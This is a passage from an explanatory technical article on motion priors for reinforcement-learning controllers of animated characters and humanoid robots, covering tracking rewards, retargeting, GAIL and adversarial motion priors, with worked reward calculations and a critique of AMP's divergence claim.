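# Motion priors learned from demonstration: specifying how a task is done

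## What does a reward for results leave open, and how can a recorded motion fill the gap?

A motion prior is a model, learned from recorded or hand-animated movement, that favours movements like those in its training data. Animators use motion priors for simulated characters, and roboticists use them for four-legged and humanoid robots. Both groups train their controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. A score for reaching a goal doesn't specify how to reach it, and trained characters often get there by flailing or limping. Nobody has a good formula for natural movement, but it is easy to record people walking, and a motion prior turns such recordings into a standard that training can use.

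Reinforcement learning divides time into short steps. At each step the agent, here a simulated body or a robot, receives a description of its situation, the state: joint angles, speeds, the tilt of the trunk. It then takes an action, usually a target angle for each joint, which a spring-like motor controller tries to reach. The rule that picks actions from states is the policy, usually a neural network. After each action the environment delivers a new state and a number, the reward. Training changes the network so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one attempt (an episode), averaged over many attempts:

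$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, the paper on which most later work of this kind builds, steer a walking character with the task reward

$$r^G=\exp\left[-2.5\,\max(0,\;v^*-v)^2\right]$$

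where v* is the commanded speed and v is the speed the character actually makes in the commanded direction. Under a command of 1 m/s, a character that manages 0.8 m/s earns 0.90 per step, and anything at 1 m/s or above earns 1. Now take two policies. One walks upright and swings its arms; the other hops on one leg with its arms overhead. If both keep up 1 m/s for 100 steps, and γ is 0.99, both have a return of 63.4. Nothing in the reward favours the walk, so the outcome depends on which gait the search happens to find (one robot dog learned to vibrate).

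In the same paper, Peng and colleagues trained a character to throw a ball at a target about three metres away. With a clip of a baseball pitch to imitate, it hit the target in 75% of trials. Without the clip, it never learned to throw. Instead, it ran at the target carrying the ball and hit it in 93% of trials, so running was the better solution to the stated problem. In a companion task, striking a target with the foot, the clip helped. The character succeeded in 99% of trials with a clip of a spinning kick and 55% without. A clip can therefore lower task performance, but it can also lead the search to a solution that trial and error alone tends to miss.

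The older remedy is to write the missing preferences down as penalties on effort, hard impacts or asymmetry. Peng and colleagues judged that such terms take considerable insight to design and often bring only modest improvement. In a sequel, *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) add that the terms need careful balancing against each other, perhaps afresh for every task. Demonstration avoids the need to define these preferences, but it requires methods for recording movement, fitting it to another body and comparing it with what the agent does.

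### From a performer to a robot

In a typical motion-capture studio, a performer wears markers near the joints. Several cameras record the markers many times a second, and software triangulates their positions and fits a skeleton to them. The result is a clip, which is a list of poses. Each pose gives the position and tilt of the trunk and the angle of every joint. For a body with 29 joints, a two-second clip at 50 frames a second contains 100 poses and 2,900 joint angles. Where there is no performer to record, animators can set the poses by hand. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated Tyrannosaurus and a dragon that way. Both kinds of clip contain positions but no forces, so the policy has to learn which torques will produce the recorded poses.

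A recording also fits only the body it came from. A robot has different limb lengths, joint limits and masses, so engineers first convert the clip, a step they call retargeting. The crudest way is to copy the joint angles across. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, list what tends to follow: floating bodies, feet that slide or sink into the floor, hands in the wrong place. Their own method pairs each human body part with a robot part, lines up the two rest poses, rescales the distances, and then solves for the robot joint angles that best reproduce the rescaled positions and orientations. The rescaling puts body part b at this offset from the robot's pelvis:

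$$\frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\,s_b\,(p_b-p_{\text{pelvis}})$$

The performer's height is h, and s_b is a scale factor that engineers set for a performer of height h_ref. If the performer's height is h_ref and the factor for the hand is 0.75, a hand 60 cm from the performer's pelvis becomes a target 45 cm from the robot's pelvis.

This step can determine whether a policy learns the motion at all. Araújo and colleagues used four methods to convert 21 clips for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot widely used in this research, and trained a separate policy on each result. The choice of method hardly mattered for 14 of the clips. But on two long dances, one widely used method sank the robot into the floor, by 60 cm in one case, and the policies trained on those versions almost never reached the end in simulation. Policies trained on the other three methods' versions finished the same dances at least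 99% of the time.

Crude conversion of a recorded motion to a new body can still be good enough in simulation. Peng and colleagues just copied joint rotations from a 45 kg humanoid to a simulated 170 kg Atlas robot and trained new policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, these scored 0.85 for running and 0.63 for a backflip. The humanoid's own policies scored about 0.01 when run unchanged on the Atlas, so the new body needed new training even though it could use the same recorded motions.

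### Measuring how far behaviour departs from a reference

To compare an agent with a demonstrator over a whole episode, one needs an account of everything each of them does. The standard one is the occupancy measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on faulty rewards, define it for a policy π as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\right]$$

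A policy's occupancy measure μ(s,a) is the share of its time, with early steps weighted more heavily, that it spends in state s taking action a. If a character takes ordinary steps for 90% of that weighted time and hops for the other 10%, its occupancy measure over the two behaviours is (0.9, 0.1). The return is, up to a constant factor, the average reward under this measure, which is the sum of μ(s,a)R(s,a) over all states and actions. If steps and hops both earn 1, then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give the same average. A task reward therefore leaves open which of the many distributions with the same average the policy produces.

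Closing the gap takes a measure of distance between distributions. Two are common. For an agent with occupancy measure μ and a reference with occupancy measure ν,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum \mu\,\ln\frac{\mu}{\nu},\qquad \chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum \mu\left(\frac{\mu}{\nu}-1\right)$$

The left-hand formula is the KL divergence and the right-hand one is the chi-squared divergence. Both are zero when the distributions match. If the reference steps 99% of the time and hops 1%, while the agent does each half the time, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), about 1.6, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01 − 1, about 24. If the reference hops only 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence to 249. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalises behaviour that the demonstrator hardly ever shows much more heavily than a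 KL penalty does.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that small differences between two policies' actions can lead to very different states later on. A policy with an extra 1% chance of stumbling at each step is close to its reference at every step, yet it has a 63% chance of stumbling at least once in 100 steps. Comparing the policies' occupancy measures captures the time spent on the floor. Engineers often compare only the actions that the two policies would choose in the same state, because that is easy to compute, but this may miss the difference.

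### Where demonstrations can enter

Demonstrations can enter at three places: the reward, the structure of the controller, or a penalty on departing from a base policy.

Training adds a style term to the task reward. This term measures how closely the agent's movement at each moment resembles the clips. The agent can still move badly, but it earns less reward when it does.

Engineers can instead build the demonstrations into the controller. They first train a low-level controller that turns short numerical codes into movements resembling the clips. They then train a second policy to perform the task, which it can do only by issuing these codes. Peng, Ma and colleagues note that the second policy can still find codes that produce unnatural movement.

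A penalty on departure subtracts from the return a multiple of the agent's divergence from a trusted base policy, such as one that imitates the demonstrator. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) used such a penalty to train a policy for the G1. Their base policy was a "teacher" that had learned with simulator data no real robot can measure. The training loss included the KL divergence between student and teacher, with a weight that fell from 0.1 to 0.07. Average errors ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than with ordinary training, which they considered a small benefit for the extra work.

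### The tracking reward

The simplest way to put a clip into the reward is to compare the character with the clip frame by frame. DeepMimic does this with a total reward of 0.7 times an imitation term plus 0.3 times the task term. The imitation term is a tracking reward with four parts:

$$r^I=0.65\,r^p+0.10\,r^v+0.15\,r^e+0.10\,r^c$$

- Pose: r^p = exp(−2 × the sum of squared joint-angle errors, in radians)
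- Velocity: r^v = exp(−0.1 × the sum of squared errors in joint speed, in radians per second)
- Hands and feet: r^e = exp(−40 × the sum of squared position errors, in metres)
- Centre of mass: r^c = exp(−10 × the squared position error, in metres)

Each part equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

If one knee and one elbow are each 0.3 radians (17 degrees) off and the other joints match, the squared errors sum to 0.18 and the pose part is exp(−0.36), or 0.70. Suppose also that the squared speed errors sum to 2, one foot is 10 cm out of place, and the centre of mass is 5 cm off. The parts for these three errors are 0.82, 0.67 and 0.98, and the weighted total of all four parts is 0.73. If the character is also doing its task perfectly, its reward for the step is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3, or 0.81.

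The weights set the trade-off between imitating the clip and doing the task. A character that ignores the clip can get at most 0.3 per step, and one that ignores the task at most 0.7. The exponentials make the reward steep near the clip and almost flat far from it. If the knee and elbow errors double, the pose part drops from 0.70 to 0.24. When each error is one radian, the pose part is 0.02 and a slightly better pose barely raises it, so the reward gives very little guidance to a character early in training whose pose is far off.

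The frame for comparison changes from moment to moment, so the policy needs an input showing where in the clip it should be. Peng and colleagues use a phase variable, a number that rises from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and, for a repeating movement such as walking, starts again at 0. In a walking clip of 1.26 seconds, the phase is 0.5 after 0.63 seconds. The phase advances with the clock whatever happens to the character. After a shove, a person might take an extra half-second to recover before walking on, but the policy has to catch up with the clip. Peng and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

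Two further techniques address the lack of guidance when the character's motion is far from the clip. Reference state initialisation starts each training episode at a random point in the clip, with the character in the pose and moving at the speed recorded there. In a backflip, a character that always starts from standing must learn a well-timed jump before it can discover that a full turn in the air earns reward, and until it can land, jumping lowers its return. If some episodes start with the character upside down in mid-air, it reaches the rewarding part immediately and can practise the landing separately.

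Early termination ends the episode as soon as the head or trunk touches the ground, and the character earns nothing for the rest of it. Falls become expensive, and the training data no longer fill up with a body struggling on the floor. Peng and colleagues trained four skills with and without each device. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Skill | Both devices | Fixed starting pose | No early termination |
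|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, characters could settle into lying on the ground and miming the movement there. The backflip row deserves a second look. Judged by its score, the policy with a fixed starting pose is nearly as good as the full method. On video it never flips: it makes a small backward hop and stays upright. A tracking reward specifies movement in far more detail than a task reward does, and a policy can still collect most of it while leaving out the one thing that makes the movement a backflip. (Most of these figures come from a single training run each, though the group saw consistent behaviour across repeats.)

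Later designs end episodes more strictly for this reason. In *OPT-Mimic*, Fuchioka, Xie and van de Panne (2022) trained a small four-legged robot on motions computed by an optimisation program rather than recorded from an animal or actor. They set a tolerance for each quantity in the reward and ended the episode when any quantity deviated from the reference by more than 2.5 times its tolerance, because otherwise training could settle on a movement that gives up one reward term completely. To prevent policies that never lift their feet, they also ended the episode when a foot was on the ground while the reference had it in the air, allowing 120 milliseconds of slack around each contact.

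### Many clips, and goals that no clip shows

Tracking suits a single clip and a goal close to what the clip shows, though the motion can depart from the clip to some extent. DeepMimic characters adapted a landing on flat ground to a landing from a two-metre ledge, and followed a winding beam after imitating only a straight walk. Tracking becomes difficult when a designer has a library of clips and a goal that requires switching between them.

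One way to use several clips is to score the character against each of them and keep the best match. This worked with five clips of walking and turning, and the character imitated the turning clips when its heading changed. When Peng and colleagues mixed very different movements, such as a frontflip and a sideflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them. They had more success training one policy per skill and switching to whichever had the highest predicted return from the current pose. Each skill then has to be trained separately, which often takes several days.

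Peng, Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the frame-by-frame comparison, which requires a way to choose the target frame. One phase variable can do this for a single clip, but a jog, a roll and a jump don't share the same timing. Larger systems therefore add a motion planner, a separate program that assembles a reference from the library for each situation, and the planner's performance then limits the character's. The error formula is also hard to design because one set of weights has to suit every skill in the library.

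Tracking also doesn't measure what designers usually want. A flawless walk scores badly if it is half a cycle behind the clip, because its left leg is where the clip has the right one. If a goal requires a turn that no clip contains, the reward distinguishes a graceful turn from a clumsy one only by how many radians and metres each is from the reference. Designers who want movement in a certain style need a measure of its resemblance to the whole collection of clips. One way to get this is to train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell clips from the agent's own movement, and use its output as the reward.

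### Tracking on humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Despite these difficulties, tracking has become a standard way to give humanoid robots a broad range of movement. Recent systems feed the reference motion to the policy frame by frame, so that one network can follow many clips. Other software or a person chooses which reference to follow.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the 2018 recipe. Its reward adds up exponential terms for the position, orientation, speed and rotation of selected body parts and subtracts penalties for jerky actions, strained joints and self-collision. Because small errors make a real robot drift across the floor, the reference moves along with the robot, so the reward can compare posture and height without requiring the robot to be at a particular spot. The method still picks starting points at random, but it starts more episodes in the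 parts of a clip where the policy has recently been failing. Without this change, training failed on three long sequences, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance. The full method used one set of training parameters to produce policies that took a G1 through consecutive cartwheels, sprints and jumps with a full turn.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the approach scales. The NVIDIA group gathered about 700 hours of motion capture, dropped clips that the robot could not execute, such as stair climbing and sitting, and trained a single policy on the remaining 611 hours, more than 100 million frames. In simulation, a clip counted as complete if the robot's pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 cm of their reference heights, even if the robot drifted across the floor. On types of movement absent from training, the largest network completed 99.6% of simulated clips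 and a network one thirty-fifth the size completed 98.0%, so size alone gave a modest gain. A real G1 completed 123 of 124 sequences.

Luo and colleagues attribute the scaling to the explicit target pose for every frame, which is also what makes tracking awkward. These targets keep the training signal informative however varied the library becomes. The researchers also argue, based on earlier studies, that a discriminator's task gets harder as the library grows and its feedback becomes less useful.

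Such training no longer needs a large laboratory. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained a G1 policy on about 11,000 motions in roughly 25 hours on one consumer graphics card, and it completed all 1,024 test motions in simulation without a fall. But on the real robot, with a 4 kg load on the hand, the elbow sagged by 15.5 degrees under a policy trained on ordinary tracking, compared with 6.6 degrees under a matching policy trained with random forces on the hands. Without a load, the two tracked about equally well. Clips record poses, and a policy can match them closely without learning to resist outside forces.

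Three papers from 2026 extend tracking. *SceneBot* adds contact with the surroundings, such as climbing stairs while carrying an object. *HuMiT* uses tracking for live remote control. Its policy receives only a compact version of the operator's movement, while the training reward uses the full version. *MimicAll* uses one policy for 4,096 body variants from 16 humanoid families. In thirty-second tests, the policy succeeded 98.3% of the time on bodies it was trained on and 93.5% on new variants from the same families.

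The component that produces the reference must now handle goals that no clip shows. In *SONIC*, a planner trained on the motion library turns a joystick command into the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement and can revise it every 100 milliseconds. A headset, video, text or music can replace the joystick, as can a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot commands. With such a model in control, the robot completed five household-style tasks 75% of the time on average, over 10 to 20 trials each. Producing the reference separately solves the problem of clip selection by moving it out of the tracking policy's training. The tracking reward does not score the choice of reference, so the policy gets the same reward for executing a badly chosen movement cleanly as it would for a good one.

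## How does an adversarial motion prior turn a set of clips into a reward?

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) scores a character's movement without choosing a clip for it to follow. Its style reward comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the clips from the character's motion. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. As the character improves, the discriminator learns to detect subtler differences, and its updated scores become the new reward. Peng and colleagues built AMP by adapting an older imitation algorithm to motion clips. Much of the reward's behaviour can be derived in a few lines of algebra, which also show that the paper is mistaken about what its loss minimises.

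### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, aimed to copy an expert from a few recordings, with no reward from the environment and no chance to ask the expert for more. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains a network on the recorded state-action pairs to predict the expert's next action. With few recordings this tends to fail, because a small error takes the agent slightly outside the recorded states, where the network predicts less accurately, so the next error is larger.

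Ho and Ermon compare distributions instead. They look for a policy whose occupancy measure, its share of time in each state and action, is close to the expert's. An exact match would be the wrong aim, because a finite recording misses nearly everything the expert might have done, and the agent would have to avoid all of it. Their algorithm, GAIL for short, therefore uses a discriminator D to penalise differences more smoothly. In the notation that Peng and colleagues use, the discriminator minimises the first expression below and the agent earns the reward in the second:

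$$-\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\ln D(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right],\qquad r=-\ln\left(1-D(s,a)\right)$$

M stands for the demonstrations and π for the policy. D lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations. An action with D = 0.1 earns a reward of 0.11, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30. (Ho and Ermon's own D is instead high for the agent.) Ho and Ermon proved that with an ideal discriminator the procedure minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures of the demonstrations and the policy. This divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

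"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports tests of its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, and each recording held about 50 pairs of state and action. On the hardest body, a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance. On an arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL. GAIL also needed a lot of practice in simulation, about as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

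Those scores measured how well the agent did the task. According to Peng and colleagues, when other groups applied the approach to human motion capture, the movement still looked much worse than tracking could produce.

### What the discriminator sees

GAIL compares states and actions, but motion clips contain no actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) removed the need for actions by learning from states alone, and its agents performed about as well as agents that had the demonstrator's actions. AMP adopts this approach, with a discriminator that receives two consecutive states, s and s′, and scores the transition between them. The policy acts 30 times a second, so each transition covers a thirtieth of a second.

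The discriminator doesn't see the full state. Peng and colleagues first reduce each state to these features:

- the forward, sideways, vertical and turning speeds of the pelvis
- the rotation of every joint
- the speed of every joint
- the positions of the hands and feet

The network's inputs are all measured relative to the character's own position and facing direction, so a walk north looks the same as a walk south, and a clip of either can serve as an example for both. Leaving joint speeds out of the inputs spoiled some movements, even though the network also receives two consecutive poses, which already imply those speeds.

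The discriminator's features also exclude task information, such as the commanded speed, the position of a target or the obstacle ahead. Nobody therefore has to label the clips by purpose, and one set of clips can serve many tasks. The drawback is that the style reward measures only whether a movement resembles the clips in general, not whether it suits the current situation.

### The least-squares loss and its ideal discriminator

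GAIL's loss passes the network's output through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Peng and colleagues were concerned that a confident discriminator would end up on the flat part and give the policy little to learn from. They replaced the loss with one that Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, had developed for generating images:

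$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[(D(s,s')-1)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(D(s,s')+1)^2\right]$$

The discriminator now solves a regression problem. Its target is 1 for transitions from the clips and −1 for transitions from the policy. The style reward is

$$r^S=\max\left[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

This reward equals 1 when D is 1, falls as D moves away from 1, and reaches 0 when D is −1. The limit at 0 matters because the network's output can fall outside the range between the two targets.

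To find out what this reward measures, suppose the discriminator could fit its loss perfectly. Let p_M be the density of a particular transition in the clips, meaning roughly how often it occurs there, and p_π its density in the policy's motion. The transition contributes p_M(D − 1)² + p_π(D + 1)² to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_M(D − 1) + p_π(D + 1) = 0, and so

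$$D=\frac{p_M-p_\pi}{p_M+p_\pi}$$

Then D − 1 is −2p_π/(p_M + p_π). Putting this into the reward formula gives

$$r^S=1-\left(\frac{p_\pi}{p_M+p_\pi}\right)^2$$

The reward depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies. The same is true of GAIL, whose ideal reward for a transition is ln(1 + p_M/p_π). For different ratios the two rules give:

| Frequency in clips : frequency in policy's motion | Ideal D in AMP | AMP reward | GAIL reward |
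|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 2.30 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 : 3 | −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 1 : 9 | −0.8 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Never in clips | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that reproduces the clips perfectly earns 0.75 per step rather than 1. It can earn more on a transition only by making it less often than the clips do, but it then makes other transitions more often than they do and earns less on those. With an ideal discriminator, 0.75 is the highest average reward any policy can reach.

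The change of loss matters less than it may seem, because the ideal least-squares discriminator contains the same information as the ideal GAIL discriminator, rescaled from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. The two approaches differ in how reliably a real network learns the discriminator and in the formula that turns its output into a reward. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) went back to the sigmoid loss and GAIL's reward formula for their version of AMP, and still trained simulated humanoids on five tasks.

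The choice of formula also affects how well the agent learns. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared several formulas while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Those that gave mostly negative rewards did badly on simplified Atari games, probably because an agent that loses points at every step gains by ending the episode. AMP's reward is never negative, which suits a method that ends the episode when the character falls. They also used a language model to propose new formulas and found one that beat GAIL's. Its reward stays between 0 and 1, as AMP's does, but is close to zero for transitions much rarer in the demonstrations than in the agent's behaviour. They attribute much of the noise in GAIL's training to its rewards for such transitions. Their argument implies that AMP's formula also rewards these transitions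 too much. When a transition is 7.4 times as common in the agent's behaviour as in the demonstrations, a ratio they associate with near-random behaviour, AMP's formula still gives 0.22, or 30% of the reward for a perfect match. They did not test AMP's formula, so this is only a prediction.

### What happens far from the clips

If no clip shows anyone hopping on one leg or lying on the floor, an ideal discriminator gives both a style reward of 0. A slightly less odd hop also gets 0, so the reward doesn't indicate how to make the motion more like the clips. Training therefore has to start with motion close to the clips, which is why AMP keeps DeepMimic's method of starting from random poses taken from them.

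Because the style reward can't fall below 0, a policy that abandons the clips loses only a limited amount of reward, however bizarre its motion. Peng and colleagues give the task and the style a weight of 0.5 each. A policy that matches the clips receives 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, per step from style, so it can lose at most that much. If hopping raised the task reward from 0.2 to 1, the policy would gain 0.4 per step from the task, leaving it 0.025 better off even if it lost all of its style reward.

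When a movement appears in neither the clips nor the policy's behavior so far, both densities are zero and the formula is undefined. The discriminator has no training data for that movement, so its output depends on how the network extrapolates. If the policy later produces the movement, it may at first earn a high style reward. The score should fall towards −1 once the discriminator has trained on enough examples.

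All of this assumes an ideal discriminator, but a perfect one would not provide a useful reward. The largest set of clips in the AMP experiments lasts 434 seconds, which makes about 13,000 transitions at 30 per second. No simulated transition will match any of them exactly, so a perfect discriminator could tell all of the character's transitions from the recorded ones and give each a reward of 0. Peng and colleagues also note that the actor's body differs from the character's, so some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for the character. The method works because a real network gives similar scores to similar movements. The style reward therefore measures closeness to the clips in a way that depends on the particular network and what it has learned by that point in training.

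### Does the loss minimise a chi-squared divergence?

Peng and colleagues state that their least-squares objective minimises the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the transitions in the clips and those of the policy, but the proof they cite, by Mao and colleagues, doesn't support this. If the statement were true, AMP would very heavily penalise movements that are rare in the clips.

Mao and colleagues write a for the discriminator's target on generated data, b for its target on real data, and c for the score the generator tries to obtain. Their result requires b − a = 2 and b − c = 1. AMP uses a = −1 and b = 1, which meets the first condition, so the second requires c = 0. But AMP's reward is highest at D = 1, so c is 1 and the second condition fails. Mao and colleagues treat c = b as a separate scheme and give no such proof for it.

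The failure is partly a technicality. Their proof puts the ideal discriminator into an expression that averages (D − c)² over both real and generated data. For AMP's targets this comes to

$$\int (p_M+p_\pi)(D-c)^2=\int\frac{(p_M-p_\pi)^2}{p_M+p_\pi}+2c^2$$

The integral on the right is the divergence in their theorem, and changing c from 0 to 1 only adds a constant. However, the expression includes an average over the real data, which they add because it doesn't involve the generator. This average is independent of the generator while D stays fixed, but an ideal D changes whenever the policy does. The AMP policy is rewarded only on its own transitions, so the constant-shift argument doesn't apply to its objective.

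Even with c = 0, the theorem concerns a different pair of distributions. It compares p_M + p_π with 2p_π, whereas Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of the clips with the policy. Mixing the policy's own density into both sides removes the heavy penalty. Take the earlier example of a demonstrator who rarely hops and an agent that hops half the time:

| Demonstrator's share of hops | Chi-squared divergence of agent from demonstrator | Divergence in the theorem | Agent's average style reward |
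|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 249 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| None | infinite | 0.67 | 0.44 |

As hopping becomes rarer in the demonstrations, the ordinary chi-squared divergence grows without limit, but the style reward hardly changes. An agent trained with AMP still does best on style by matching the clips, but AMP penalizes behaviour that never appears in the clips only slightly more than behaviour that rarely does. Anyone who wants a strong penalty for behaviour the demonstrator never shows will need to add it separately.

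Choosing c = 1 was probably still right for a reward. With c = 0, a transition three times as common in the clips as in the policy's motion (D = 0.5) would score the same as one a third as common (D = −0.5), so training would not favor the first. The evidence for images is mixed. Mao and colleagues saw similar results from the two schemes in 2016, but Mao, Li and colleagues reported better images with c = 0 in *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017).

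### Keeping the training stable

Adversarial training has a reputation for instability because each network's problem changes whenever the other one learns. One cause is a discriminator whose score has a nonzero gradient at the recorded motions. If the score rises slightly as a recorded stride gets longer, the policy can get more reward by taking longer strides than any actor took. The discriminator's next updates lower the score for those strides, the policy shortens them again, and the cycle may repeat.

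Peng and colleagues therefore add a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

$$\frac{w}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\left\|\nabla_{\phi}D(\phi)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here φ stands for the features of a recorded transition, the gradient measures how much D would change if those features changed slightly, and w is 10. The penalty flattens the score around the clips, so the policy gains little by going slightly beyond them. Once the policy matches the clips, an ideal discriminator incurs no penalty because it outputs 0 everywhere.

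When Peng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, the penalty mattered most. Without it, the policies' performance swung widely during training, the finished motions had visible faults, and many skills needed much more training. The benefit may depend on the problem, though. Chirra and colleagues tried GAIL on three simplified Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The penalty raised the score in two games but lowered it from 1.18 to 0.52 in the third, and the average over the three fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

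A second safeguard is the replay buffer, which holds 100,000 past transitions and supplies the discriminator's examples of the policy's motion. Without it, the discriminator could fit only the latest batch and stop detecting faults that the policy had just dropped. At 4,096 new transitions per round, the buffer covers about the last 24 rounds, so p_π in the ideal formula becomes the average density over recent policies. A movement that the policy has just begun to make is still rare in the buffer, so it gets a higher reward than it will later.

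One round of training goes as follows:

1. The character starts from random poses in the clips and acts under the current policy. In most tasks an episode ends early if anything but a foot touches the ground. Tasks with rolls or falls drop this rule.
2. The discriminator scores each transition. The program converts the score into a style reward and adds it to the task reward, each with a weight of 0.5.
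3. The new transitions go into the replay buffer.
4. The discriminator trains on batches of 256 transitions from the clips and 256 from the buffer, using the least-squares loss plus the gradient penalty.
5. The policy trains on the new episodes with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update.

The policy needs no phase variable and no target pose, because nothing in the reward refers to a particular frame of a particular clip.

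### Changing gait without a planner

The benefit is clearest in a task where a simulated humanoid has to move in a commanded direction at a commanded speed between 1 and 5 m/s. Peng and colleagues supplied 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running. They did not label the gaits or specify which gait to use at each speed. The trained character walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran as the command approached 4.5 m/s. It leaned into turns and slowed down before sharp changes of direction. Its average task reward was 90% of the maximum.

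The character switches gaits because of how the two rewards combine. The task reward is exp(−0.25(v* − v)²), where v* is the commanded speed and v is the speed in the commanded direction. Suppose the command is 4.5 m/s and the discriminator is ideal. A character that runs at 4.5 m/s in the manner of the clips earns 0.5 × 1 for the task plus 0.5 × 0.75 for style, or 0.88. If it walks naturally at 1.5 m/s, the task reward drops to 0.11 and the total to 0.43. If it reaches 4.5 m/s in a gait that no clip shows, it loses the style reward and earns 0.50. Running therefore earns the most at this command, and walking earns the most at 1 m/s for the same reason. The task reward selects among the gaits in the clips, a job that a tracking system gives to a motion planner. To check that the clips mattered, Peng and colleagues trained characters on walking clips alone, and those characters never ran.

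Changing the clips while keeping the task the same changes how the character performs it. With a single 18-second clip of a zombie walk and a fixed command of 1 m/s, the character shambled in the commanded direction and earned 94% of the maximum task reward. With clips of a person moving stealthily, it earned 89%. When the researchers added clips of people getting up from the floor, the character learned to recover from falls and carry on with its task. It also learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards, which got it back on its feet sooner, even though none of the clips showed a roll.

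This kind of selection also has a weakness, even with an ideal discriminator. Suppose that half the recorded time is walking and half running, but the commands call for running 80% of the time. Running is then more common in the policy's motion than in the clips, so it earns a style reward of 1 − (0.8/1.3)², or 0.62, while walking earns 0.92. Walking earns the higher style reward even when the command calls for running, because the discriminator does not receive the command. In practice the task reward can outweigh a gap of this size, but Mo and colleagues consider the problem serious enough to add a second network that takes the task into account and gives more weight to clips relevant to the current situation. Their characters earned a higher task reward than with plain AMP on all five tasks.

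### Accuracy on single clips

AMP gives up the frame-by-frame comparison, so it ought to copy a single clip less exactly than tracking does. To measure the difference, Peng and colleagues trained both methods on 20 individual clips, with no task reward. They lined up each result with its clip in time, so that a character that was merely early or late would not lose marks. They then averaged the distance between each joint and its recorded position, measured relative to the pelvis. Some of the results, in centimetres:

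| Clip | Tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walk | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Humanoid run | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Humanoid spinning kick | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Humanoid backflip | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Humanoid sideflip | 19.1 | 12.4 |
| Dog trot | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Tyrannosaurus turn | 9.8 | 28.4 |

Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of the 20 clips, all but the sideflip and a spin. AMP's error was typically about 40% larger, and on a few clips two to three times as large. Peng and colleagues call the quality comparable, which seems fair for the walk, where the difference is about a centimetre, but generous for the backflip or the dinosaur's turn. Tracking also generally learned faster. It can end an episode as soon as the pose strays too far from the clip, which helps with acrobatics. AMP can't do this because it has no current frame to compare the pose with, and on a front flip it learned to shuffle forwards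 instead.

The comparison somewhat favours tracking, which trains on an error close to the one the researchers measured. AMP came this close using the same reward formula for every clip and body, with no hand-set weights for poses, speeds and foot positions. Tracking is still the better method for a single clip.

### The cost of training

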